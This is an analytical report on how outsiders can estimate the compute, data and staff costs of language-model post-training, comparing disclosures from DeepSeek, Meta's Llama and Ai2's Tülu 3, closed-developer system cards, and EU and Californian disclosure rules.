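Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI estimated its cost without knowing any of these GPU hours. It estimated that the RL run for R1-Zero used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. It considered doubling this to include R1's later RL, but it was unsure of its inputs and settled on $1 million for everything between V3 and R1. That is 3.4 times the disclosed total of $294,000. For R1-Zero alone, the estimate was about five times the disclosed cost.

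An error of that size is respectable for an outside estimate, but it resulted from two much larger errors that mostly cancelled out.

| Input for R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's figures | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.8 |
| Rollouts per update | 65,536 | 512 | 128 |
| Tokens per rollout | 4,000 | 6,000 (assumed) | 0.7 |
| Total FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 65 |
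| FLOP per second per chip | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 13 |
| GPU-hours | 490,000 | 101,000 | 5 |

The January paper didn't give the number of rollouts per update, so Epoch AI used the figure from an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. This made its estimate of the arithmetic about 65 times too high. Epoch AI also assumed that RL would use the chips as efficiently as pre-training had, which made its estimate of their speed about 13 times too high. The errors partly cancel, so the estimated chip time was about five times too high.

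Epoch AI named the batch size as its biggest source of uncertainty, but the example it gave was an error of a factor of two. It was more confident about efficiency, arguing that RL would cost as much as pre-training only if utilisation were about 5%, which it considered unrealistic. Actual utilisation was probably even lower, but RL still cost far less than pre-training because there were far fewer rollouts than Epoch AI had assumed.

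It also checked its result against DeepSeek's prices. Generating 2 trillion tokens would have cost a customer $2.2 million at V3's original price and $600,000 at the discounted one, which seemed to support a figure of around $1 million. But the 2 trillion tokens came from the same assumed batch size, the estimate's most doubtful input, so the check was worth much less than an independent one. R1-Zero's actual rollouts totaled about 32 billion tokens if they averaged 6,000 each.

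When a paper gives the number of chips and the length of the run, multiplying the two avoids both problems. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the costs of many small RL projects this way where it can. For example, it calculates 1,536 GPU-hours for a 4-billion-parameter model reported to have trained on four servers of eight H100s for around two days. When a project didn't report its hours, the paper estimates them from the hardware, the prompts and rollouts per step, and the number of steps shown in published training curves. It also labels each cost as a measurement or an estimate. The same labels would help anyone collecting figures from several papers, because measurements and estimates can differ in reliability by an order of magnitude.

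The recipe formula also leaves out chips that neither generate answers nor train the model. *Thomson*, a 2026 report on models trained by continuing from existing ones, describes reserving 32 Nvidia B200 chips in every RL stage for a judge model that scored the answers. The team counts these chips for the full length of each stage, even if the judge was idle. R1-Zero needed no such judge because simple rules scored its answers, but R1's last 400 updates used reward models.

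### Hours and ratios from other open-weight developers

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese developer MiniMax, reports that the full RL stage of training its reasoning model took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, so the stated figures are consistent with a price of $2.07 an hour. The run took about 1.8 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero and R1 together. The cost covers both released versions of M1, because one is an intermediate stage of the other.

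Like DeepSeek's $294,000, the $534,700 covers only part of the cost of training the model. Before RL, MiniMax trained an existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it. M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters, so the extra tokens took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Denain and Wu's 15–35% utilisation for this type of training, that is 1.7–3.9 million GPU-hours, or $3.3–7.7 million at $2 an hour. The continued training cost roughly 6 to 14 times as much as the RL run. This report counts it as mid-training, so M1's post-training cost is a little over $534,700, plus experiments and data. The RL run cost less than half a percent of the R&D compute spending in MiniMax's company accounts.

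Several reports from 2026 also publish GPU-hours, mostly for smaller projects. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours in total, including about 235,000 for pre-training and about 4,000 for post-training. At its price of €2 per GPU-hour, post-training cost about €8,000. It reports that utilisation during post-training was well below 10%. However, the FLOP it gives for those 4,000 hours work out at 8% of an A100's peak, the same percentage it used for one of the earlier training stages. The 8% may therefore be an assumption carried over from that stage, so the GPU-hours are safer to use than the FLOP.

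*Thomson* gives 87,842 B200-hours for its larger model and 35,207 for its smaller one. These totals cover all the training the team did, so they aren't comparable with the RL figures above. The team measured utilisation on the smaller model and applied it to the larger one, so the larger model's published FLOP figure is an estimate. The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* started from a base model trained by Nvidia, so dividing its post-training hours by its own total would make post-training's share look much larger than it is for a model built from scratch.

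DeepSeek's next disclosure, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), was that its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost. The paper gives no GPU hours, and the figure refers to post-training in the introduction but to RL in the results section. It's also unclear whether the figure includes the separate specialist models that DeepSeek trained with large-scale RL in six domains, including mathematics, programming and search. DeepSeek used these models to produce training data for the final model, which then went through thousands more RL steps.

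The pre-training cost also depends on which training is counted. V3.2 descends from V3, and 10% of V3's pre-training is 266,000 H800-hours, or about $530,000. DeepSeek later trained the model on another 946 billion tokens to introduce a more efficient form of attention. At V3's speed, those tokens would add about 170,000 hours to pre-training, which would raise the 10% figure by 17,000 hours to about 283,000. Both figures are minimums, because DeepSeek writes that the post-training budget exceeds 10% of the pre-training cost.

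| Model | Post-training GPU-hours | What the figure covers | Compared with pre-training hours |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 (H800) | SFT and RL, without the R1-series models it learned from | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 (H800) | R1-Zero, SFT data and R1 | 5.5% |
| MiniMax-M1 | about 258,000 (H800) | RL only | not stated |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 266,000 (H800, inferred) | post-training or RL only | over 10% |
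| EngGPT2 | about 4,000 (A100) | fine-tuning and alignment | 1.7% |

The inferred figure for V3.2 assumes that DeepSeek measured cost in GPU-hours or dollars. R1-Zero's RL took about 0.4% as many FLOP as V3's pre-training but 3.8% as many GPU-hours, because each GPU performed only about a tenth as many FLOP per hour. At that rate, if DeepSeek instead meant 10% of pre-training FLOP, the RL would have taken about as many GPU-hours as pre-training and cost over $5 million. The lower figure is more likely because "cost" more naturally means hours or money, but an estimator should find out which unit an announced percentage refers to before using it.

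On the more natural reading, DeepSeek's post-training share roughly doubled between R1 and V3.2, which came out less than a year apart. DeepSeek expects more RL to bring further gains, and says open models trail closed ones on hard tasks partly because they get too little post-training compute. That suggests closed developers spend a larger share, though DeepSeek has no inside knowledge of their budgets.

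The pre-training behind these percentages is growing too. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about three times as much arithmetic as V3's. At the same efficiency and on the same chips, a constant 10% share would cost three times as much. The recipe formula is also harder to apply to V4, because DeepSeek again trained a specialist for each domain, then merged them by having a single model write its own answers and learn from the specialists' predictions. An estimator would have to run the formula once for each specialist and again for the merger, and include the computation the specialists use to process the text during the merger.

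## Llama and Tülu 3: estimating from data and recipes

DeepSeek published enough settings for outsiders to check R1-Zero's training hours. In 2023 and 2024, Meta described how it collected and filtered post-training data for its Llama models, but not what post-training cost or how many GPU-hours it took. An estimator therefore has to start from the data and the method.

The best-known estimates come from Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and worked on post-training at Ai2. He also helped build Tülu 3, Ai2's attempt to match Llama 3.1's post-training on a far smaller budget. Tülu 3 therefore provides a second recipe for similar post-training.

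### Llama 2: counts without prices

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta turned its base model into a chat model. Meta first bought example answers from outside vendors and stopped at 27,540. By then the fine-tuned model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', so Meta moved most of the effort to collecting comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, picked the better one and rated the difference on a four-point scale. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons.

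Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches because the chat model's answers changed as it improved, and a reward model trained only on earlier answers scored the new ones less reliably. Meta trained five versions of the chat model this way. The early versions relied on rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those picks. Later Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL method.

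The paper's total of 3.3 million Nvidia A100 GPU-hours covers only pre-training, for models of four sizes. The 70-billion-parameter model used 1.72 million of those hours to process 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.16 million tokens per GPU-hour. The table applies that speed to SFT and the reward models to estimate some of the post-training hours.

| Training for the 70B chat model | What Meta published | Implied A100-hours |
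|---|---|---:|
| SFT | 27,540 examples of up to 4,096 tokens, two passes | under 200 |
| One reward model | up to 2.9 million comparisons, including public ones, one pass | up to 3,000 |
| PPO | 200–400 iterations of about 330 seconds | 18–37 per chip |
| Rejection sampling | method only | unknown |

Meta didn't say how many chips it used for PPO. Even if it used 1,000, the longest run would have taken about 37,000 GPU-hours. Adding SFT and two reward models (one for helpfulness and one for safety) brings the total to about 43,000 GPU-hours, or $86,000 at $2 an hour. Repeating all of it ten times would cost less than $1 million. Rejection sampling would add to this, but the human comparisons were probably a much larger expense.

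### Llama 3.1: percentages instead of counts

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, covers Llama 3.1, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. Post-training took six rounds. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons and trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far. It then typically sampled 10–30 answers to each prompt, fine-tuned on the best ones, and finished with DPO. Meta preferred DPO to PPO partly because DPO needed less compute on large models.

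This time Meta broke down the preference data by category but did not give its size. General English accounted for 82% of comparisons, coding for 7%, reasoning and tools for 6%, and other languages for 5%. Each comparison also took more work than before, because Meta encouraged annotators to improve the winning answer after choosing it.

Meta also discarded some of the comparisons it had paid for, training only on pairs in which the annotator had rated the winner "better" or "significantly better", the top two of four levels. Meta doesn't report the fraction it discarded, but if it was half, each usable comparison would have cost twice what Meta paid per comparison.

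Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for SFT. For about a million of them, the model wrote a solution and tests, ran both, and revised whatever failed. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check, so here too it used compute on an unknown number of examples that it rejected.

Sampling the answers probably cost little by comparison. The final answers in Meta's SFT data average 310 tokens. Assuming a million prompts, generating 20 answers of that length to each takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP on the 405B model. On H100s at 5% utilisation, that is about 28,000 GPU-hours, or $56,000. At 1% utilisation, it would be $280,000. Even several million prompts in each round wouldn't bring the cost near $50 million.

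Training a coding specialist could have cost Meta more. Meta branched off from the main pre-training run, trained the specialist on another trillion tokens, mostly code, and used it to collect annotations and generate examples. If it had all 405 billion parameters, the extra training took 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation on H100s, that is about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or $3.4 million. Continued training of this kind usually counts as mid-training, but Meta did it to improve post-training, and an estimator who looks only at the SFT and DPO runs would miss it.

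### What Meta discloses now

Meta has not disclosed this kind of detail for Muse Spark, a closed model it introduced in April 2026. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. One of the few clues about human work comes from Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026), which reports that more than 1,000 physicians helped to curate the model's health data. We can't estimate a cost from that number without knowing their hours or pay.

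Later documents follow the same pattern. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) has more than 100 pages on risks, behaviour and capabilities but no section on training resources. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which introduced its most capable models, credits larger base models and scaled-up RL but doesn't quantify either.

Recent open-weight releases still give less detail than older ones did. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. The RL recipe formula uses active parameters, but the announcement gives none of the other inputs. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, which covers a smaller open model, lists the training data size as undisclosed.

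### Lambert's estimates

At the start of 2025, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Meta had spent well under $1 million on post-training for the first LLaMA, which had only instruction tuning. The estimate was $10–20 million for Llama 2 and more than $50 million, possibly much more, for Llama 3.1. Lambert wrote that the numbers came mainly from headcount and data costs, with compute pushing them higher, but it's unclear whether the figures already include compute.

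| Input | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $10–20 million | over $50 million | Lambert's estimate |
| Comparisons | 1.42 million | similar to Llama 2 | Meta for Llama 2, Lambert for Llama 3.1 |
| Price per comparison | $5–20 | $5–20 | Lambert's general estimate |
| Post-training staff | not given | about 200 | Lambert |
| Pay and length of project | not given | not given | — |
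| Compute | not itemised | not itemised | — |

Meta published only one input, the number of comparisons for Llama 2, which was 1.42 million. If the full $10–20 million went to data, each comparison would have cost $7–14. If a third went to staff and compute, each would have cost about $5–9.

Both ranges fit Lambert's price of $5–20 per comparison, but this is weak support because the total and the price both come from him. Meta has never published what it paid. At Lambert's price, the comparisons alone would cost $7–28 million, and the top of that range exceeds his total.

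Working time gives a rough independent check. The average answer was 234 tokens, so an annotator had to write a short prompt and read two answers totaling perhaps 350 words, plus any earlier conversation. If that took five minutes, $7–14 per comparison is $85–170 an hour. That seems high for judging mostly general conversation in 2023, even though the price would also have to cover the vendor's margin, quality checks and rejected work. Either the comparisons took longer than five minutes or Meta paid less than the estimate implies. At $2 each, all 1.42 million comparisons would have cost $2.8 million.

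For Llama 3.1, staff matter more. If data cost $10–20 million, the $50 million floor leaves $30–40 million for everything else, or $150,000–200,000 for each of the 200 people. At an assumed $400,000 a year for pay and overheads, that covers less than six months of work. A full year of staffing would cost $80 million before any data or computing. Lambert's "over $50 million" is therefore plausible, but mostly because it is a floor. The real figure depends on how long the team worked and how many of the 200 worked on Llama 3.1 throughout, neither of which is public.

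These estimates also cover model families. The Llama 3.1 team produced chat versions in three sizes, so the $50 million isn't comparable to a figure for one model.

### Tülu 3: cheap runs, many experiments

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and replaced Meta's post-training with their own: SFT, then DPO, then RL on problems whose answers a program can check. They released the data and code, and the run times are short enough to convert into costs by hand. Lambert gave the run times for the 8B model in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*. The DPO time he gave appears to be for the 8B model too.

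| Run | Time and H100s | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 8B SFT | about a day on 32 | 770 | $1,500 |
| 8B DPO | 6–12 hours on 16–32 | 96–384 | $190–770 |
| 70B DPO | about 19 hours on 64 | 1,200 | $2,400 |

Lambert also said that DPO costs about a quarter as much as SFT, and that a long RL run can cost almost as much as SFT, especially at 70B. Those ratios give about 1,700 GPU-hours for all three stages of the 8B model and 11,000 for the 70B model. Together, the final runs cost around $25,000. The 70B figure is extrapolated from one stage and could easily be off by a factor of two.

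Finding the recipe took far more compute than running it. Lambert told The Cognitive Revolution that the team trained about 1,000 8B models, then checked promising settings at 70B. *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, from Lambert's Manning book on post-training, describes thousands of experiments and evaluations at about that scale. A full SFT run for each of the 1,000 models would have taken 770,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.5 million, while DPO alone would have taken about 190,000 GPU-hours and cost $380,000. The actual total is probably in between, since many experiments use less data or stop early.

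According to a rule of thumb in the same appendix, developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs. The estimate for Tülu 3 is 15 to 60 times, which is within that range, and Olmo 3's measured multiplier of 13 is near the bottom. These figures are not fully independent evidence, because Lambert supplied both the rule and the numbers for Tülu 3, and Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were both Ai2 projects.

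As with Olmo 3, the multiplier depends on which final runs go in the denominator. The same experiments took 110 to 450 times as many hours as the final 8B runs alone. Ai2 also released a 405B version of Tülu 3, and including it would reduce the multiplier to between 2.5 and 10 if training hours rose in proportion to model size. A developer that tests ideas on small models and then trains a very large one should therefore have a low multiplier.

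For the same reason, the rule works badly for long RL runs. DeepSeek reported 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, and multiplying that by 100 gives 14.7 million GPU-hours, more than five times what it used to pre-train V3. An estimator can use a multiplier of 10 to 100 for short post-training runs on small models, but the upper half of that range is hard to believe for a frontier model with weeks of RL.

Lambert puts the full cost of Tülu 3 at more than $1 million, and a rough estimate supports this. The team had 10 to 20 people. Fifteen people working for four months is five person-years, or $1 million at an assumed $200,000 per person-year, and the experiments add at least several hundred thousand dollars. The whole project therefore cost at least 40 times as much as its final runs.

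### Judgements and answers from other companies' models

Human preference data was the largest item in Lambert's estimate for Llama 2. Ai2 bought none for Tülu 3 and had language models judge the answers instead. Lambert explains in his launch post, *Tülu 3*, that open groups can't afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

The launch post describes preference datasets of more than 300,000 prompts. At $5–20 per judgement, one human comparison for each prompt would have cost $1.5–6 million. At Lambert's price of less than one cent per judgement, using a model instead would cost under $3,000. Even several model judgements per prompt would cost far less than one human comparison.

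Human and model judgements aren't equivalent, though. Lambert cites a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while model preferences have little noise but more bias. A developer that switches to model judges inherits their errors.

Ai2 also trained on answers written by stronger models such as GPT-4. OpenAI had already paid to develop GPT-4, and Ai2 paid at most the price of using it. Lambert notes in his launch post that closed companies avoid doing this because OpenAI's terms of service forbid it. Meta had to build its own stronger model, the 405B, before it could use that model to write training data for its smaller ones.

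A teacher model also helps less when the student is just as capable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 8B and 70B models improved a lot when trained on data from a larger model, but that training the 405B model on its own answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta got useful data only after it ran the model's code and used the results to correct the model's mistakes. Tülu 3's budget is therefore no better than Olmo 3's as a guide to what a frontier developer pays for new data.

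### What an outsider can reconstruct

A detailed recipe is good evidence of what it would cost to repeat a project. Lambert and colleagues roughly repeated Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1. On Ai2's own set of benchmarks, their 8B model averaged 65.1 against 62.9 for Meta's version, and their 70B model averaged 76.2 against 74.1.

It doesn't follow that Meta could have done the job for $1 million. Ai2 had Meta's report to learn from, Meta's finished models as a target, and stronger models to write and judge its data. It also had a narrower goal than Meta, which was building products for a much wider range of uses. Lambert said Tülu 3 would be weaker than Llama in long conversations, which Ai2 didn't test as heavily, and that the team had worked especially hard on mathematics scores.

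The recipe is most useful for estimating the compute used in the final runs. Given the model size, tokens, number of passes and hardware, an outsider can usually estimate it to within a factor of a few. Llama 2 shows that even a generous allowance for this compute may be a small part of the budget. The counts of examples also set a minimum for how much data the developer obtained.

The recipe doesn't show what the developer bought and discarded, what it paid, or how many experiments it ran. For Llama 2, raising the assumed price of a comparison from $2 to $20 adds about $25 million to the estimate, while all the reconstructed computing costs less than $100,000. Better guesses about chip efficiency would therefore hardly change the total. An estimator who has a recipe but no accounts should focus on annotation prices and staff time.

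## What closed developers disclose and withhold

Meta's Llama reports described a training recipe but left out prices and staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose none of this for their newest models. They publish system cards and a few legally required documents, and occasionally remark that RL has grown tenfold. These sources contain few usable numbers, but they help an estimator identify what to count.

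### System cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, mostly about testing and safety. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and less than two pages in total cover training data, post-training and paid workers.

Anthropic lists its data sources as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It describes post-training in one sentence, saying that after pre-training the model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to make it an assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The passage doesn't mention RL, even though Kaplan has described RL as the stage in which Claude learns to solve science problems and write code.

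Anthropic finds its crowd workers through data-work platforms. The workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave (adversarial testing). Anthropic requires the platforms to pay fairly and keep working conditions safe, but the passage gives no pay rates, hours or headcount. Its list of jobs is probably also an incomplete guide to costs, since it leaves out writing tasks and building training environments. Anthropic reportedly has thousands of these environments, which its own engineers, specialist suppliers or other models may have built.

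The card is more useful for deciding what to count. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so an estimate should count their post-training only once. But Anthropic also produced a "helpful-only" version without safeguards and evaluated several snapshots from different points in training. An estimate that covers only the released model's final run would omit those costs.

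Earlier and later cards add little. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new card in his newsletter, reports no meaningful differences in the training section of the next card. He also relays that the evaluation group METR tested an early version of that model, which was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Post-training that early version also cost money.

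According to its contents page, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has its sections on training data and crowd workers on a single page. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, from DeepLearning.AI's The Batch, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, and *Behold Mythos!*, from the same publisher, lists the same items for Fable 5. The Batch does report that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. An estimator can therefore leave out cybersecurity environments, but doesn't know how many other environments there were.

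OpenAI's description of its training data barely changes from one model to the next. *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI used the same words for GPT-5.6 and again in that model's August 2026 update. The description's only reference to paid annotators is "human trainers", and it groups them with unpaid users.

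In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and ends by page 7. The contents page also lists "Alignment Values Training" and "Metagaming in Training" much later, so a search for remarks about post-training should cover the whole card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) keeps the "Model Data and Training" heading. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news article on the version of GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT, relays an explanation that RL teaches OpenAI's reasoning models to think at length, try different approaches and catch their own mistakes. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, counts RL among the company's "big bets", which suggests heavy spending but doesn't give an amount.

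### OpenAI's European training summary

A form that EU law requires is a better source than any of these cards. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names three of the models that generated its synthetic data: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI also used specialised models, some its own and some from other companies, to write examples for purposes such as instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. OpenAI and its vendors created more data for a wide variety of tasks, including examples of real office work that OpenAI worked on with experienced professionals.

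OpenAI therefore paid for computing for synthetic data and also paid vendors and professionals, but the summary has no amounts for either. OpenAI also trained on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. Those conversations cost little to collect because customers produce them while using the products, though OpenAI still has to filter them.

According to the form, OpenAI's web crawl for the model ended around May 2026, but the newest training data dates from as late as 6 August, four weeks before the model went on sale in the EU. The later data therefore came from a source other than the crawler. It may have been post-training data, which would mean post-training was still going on in August, but it could equally well have been partner content or product conversations. Even with firm start and end dates for post-training, calculating GPU-hours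 would also require the number of chips used.

OpenAI also states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Kourabi and Patel reported that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o as a base. Astra evidently uses a different base, so an estimator has to add the cost of a new base model. The summary also applies to all later releases in the same "model lifecycle". If GPT-6.2 is one of them, it probably shares Astra's base, and OpenAI's total should include the cost of that base only once.

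Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro is slightly more specific about methods. Google lists instruction examples, human preferences and RL data, including problems in multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and names its own TPU chips as the hardware, but gives no chip-hours. Google has published environmental figures for its open Gemma models, but Morrison and colleagues note that the 2024 report contains a single emissions total for pre-training, with no breakdown by model or stage.

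A breakdown of emissions would have been useful, because emissions can be converted back into chip time. Olmo 3's final runs emitted 647 tonnes over 1.49 million GPU-hours, about one tonne for every 2,300 GPU-hours. Another developer's rate would depend on its chips and electricity supply, but an estimator could adjust for both.

The table shows what the passages on training contain. "No figure" means that the passage doesn't give the number, though the company may have published it elsewhere.

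| Quantity | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 card | OpenAI: EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | Google: Gemini 3 Pro card |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute | No figure | No figure | Method named, no figure |
| Rollout tokens | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Number of training environments | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Spending on human data | Jobs described, no figure | Vendors and professionals mentioned, no figure | Preference data mentioned, no figure |
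| Development compute | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Synthetic data from other models | Used, no amount | Used, three models named, no amount | No amount |
| Post-training staff | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Share spent on safety | No figure | No figure | No figure |

### Growth without a starting point

Developers are more willing to disclose how fast their RL compute is growing than how much they use. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported using about ten times as much RL compute as it had for o1, but it didn't give the amount for either model.

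OpenAI has said that o3's reasoning training used ten times as much compute as o1's, but not how much either used. Epoch AI guessed that o1's probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Since o1 and o3 were reportedly both built on GPT-4o, o3's could have taken anything up to about 100% of that pre-training compute, which rules out very little. If o1 resembled R1-Zero, whose RL took about 0.4% as many FLOP as its base model's pre-training, o3's share would be about 4%. OpenAI's factor of ten is consistent with both the 4% and the 100% figure, which differ by a factor of 25.

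Extrapolating from such ratios makes the estimates less reliable. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and that it could soon make up most of the total. At tenfold every four months, a company that started at 1% of the compute of a pre-training run would reach the equivalent of ten such runs after one year and 10,000 after two, which nobody could pay for. Growth must have slowed at some point, and the estimate depends heavily on when.

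The baseline, R, may also be wrong. In the same article, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's RL used 20% as much compute as its base model's training. DeepSeek's later figures imply about 0.4%, so that estimate was roughly 50 times too high. A guess at R can therefore easily contain a larger error than the ratio that multiplies it.

xAI came closer to supplying a baseline of its own. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it announced that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute it had used before. This ties RL to pre-training at a ratio of roughly one to one. Anyone with a trustworthy figure for Grok 4's pre-training would therefore have one for its RL, but the announcement contained no such figure.

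It also didn't say how long the RL ran. If the RL used the whole cluster, each day took 4.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $9.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or about $290 million for a month. These figures are upper limits for a given running time, because an RL run may use only part of a cluster, as Ai2's did when it used 224 of 1,024 chips.

As with DeepSeek-V3.2, the cost estimate for Grok 4 depends on the unit used to compare compute. If its pre-training and RL stages used equal GPU-hours, they cost the same. If they used equal FLOP and the RL was as inefficient as R1-Zero's, the RL cost about ten times as much as the pre-training.

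Cursor said that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training its base model. This statement has the same problem, and it gives only a lower bound. Cursor also reported a twentyfold increase in RL over the previous version. If the two versions share a base and nearly all of the post-training compute was RL, the previous version's RL took more than 5% of the base's pre-training compute. An estimator can't convert that 5% into GPU-hours or dollars without knowing the size of the base.

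Cursor's Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, so the training compute of its base model can be estimated from public figures. Moonshot reports 32 billion active parameters for this model family. It trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then on about 15 trillion more to produce K2.5. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to the training it added, which leaves 15% for the base. The added training therefore used about 5.7 times as much compute as the base, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

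Cursor's 85% figure is the most informative ratio that any of the three companies has published, but the cost it implies still varies tenfold with utilisation. On H100s at 30% utilisation, which is typical of pre-training, the added training would take about 31 million GPU-hours and cost $62 million. At 3%, the central value for long RL runs, it would take 310 million GPU-hours and cost $620 million. If the 85% is a share of GPU-hours rather than FLOP, the cost is close to $62 million regardless of RL utilisation, provided that the base ran at about 30%. These figures include any mid-training that Cursor did.

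### What the law obtains and who sees it

European regulators can get much more than this. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover training methods, key design choices, the computing used for training (in FLOP, for example), training time and energy consumption. The annex doesn't require a breakdown of compute by training stage. The Commission could obtain one by requesting further information under Article 91, but confidentiality rules would keep it from the public. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents, which need not include compute.

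The public summary of training content is a form that records the size of the training data in broad bands. OpenAI ticked the highest band every time: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Models trained on 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would have the same box ticked. Each band covers all stages of training together, so even several million post-training examples would make no visible difference. The form also lets developers leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, and it has no line for rollouts, compute or spending.

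Compute thresholds reveal slightly more. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the Commission. This total includes fine-tuning and RL as well as pre-training. An outsider who learns that a model is over the threshold therefore knows the minimum total compute, but not how it was divided between stages.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, explicitly including those used for later fine-tuning and RL. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model above the compute threshold, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and their assessment of its risks. They don't have to publish training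 compute or cost, and they may redact trade secrets.

The threshold may also miss many important models. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the reporting duty for new frontier models wouldn't apply to them. Anthropic publishes system cards regardless. Its Frontier Compliance Framework explains how it meets the Californian and European rules, but covers assessing and reducing risks, not the resources that went into training.

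None of these laws requires a developer to publish a separate figure for post-training.

### Why developers keep quiet, and the replies

Developers have been voluntarily disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The index found companies most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and what effects the models have. xAI scored 14 and IBM scored 95. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can be open if it chooses, although IBM has less to lose than a company at the frontier.

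Developers have disclosed little about paid data work since the index began. In the first edition, from 2023, they earned less than a fifth of the available points for data labour and did no better on compute.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety, which have become the standard reasons for not disclosing such details. Both concerns are real, because a rival that knew how OpenAI divided its compute could see which methods OpenAI considered promising, and a detailed account of the training method could help someone build a similar model without the safeguards.

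Companies also worry about rivals copying their models. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, or training K3 on Fable 5's output. The Batch reports that outside experts doubted this because Fable 5 had been publicly available for only a few weeks. Distillation requires a model's answers, so knowing what Anthropic spent on post-training wouldn't help anyone do it.

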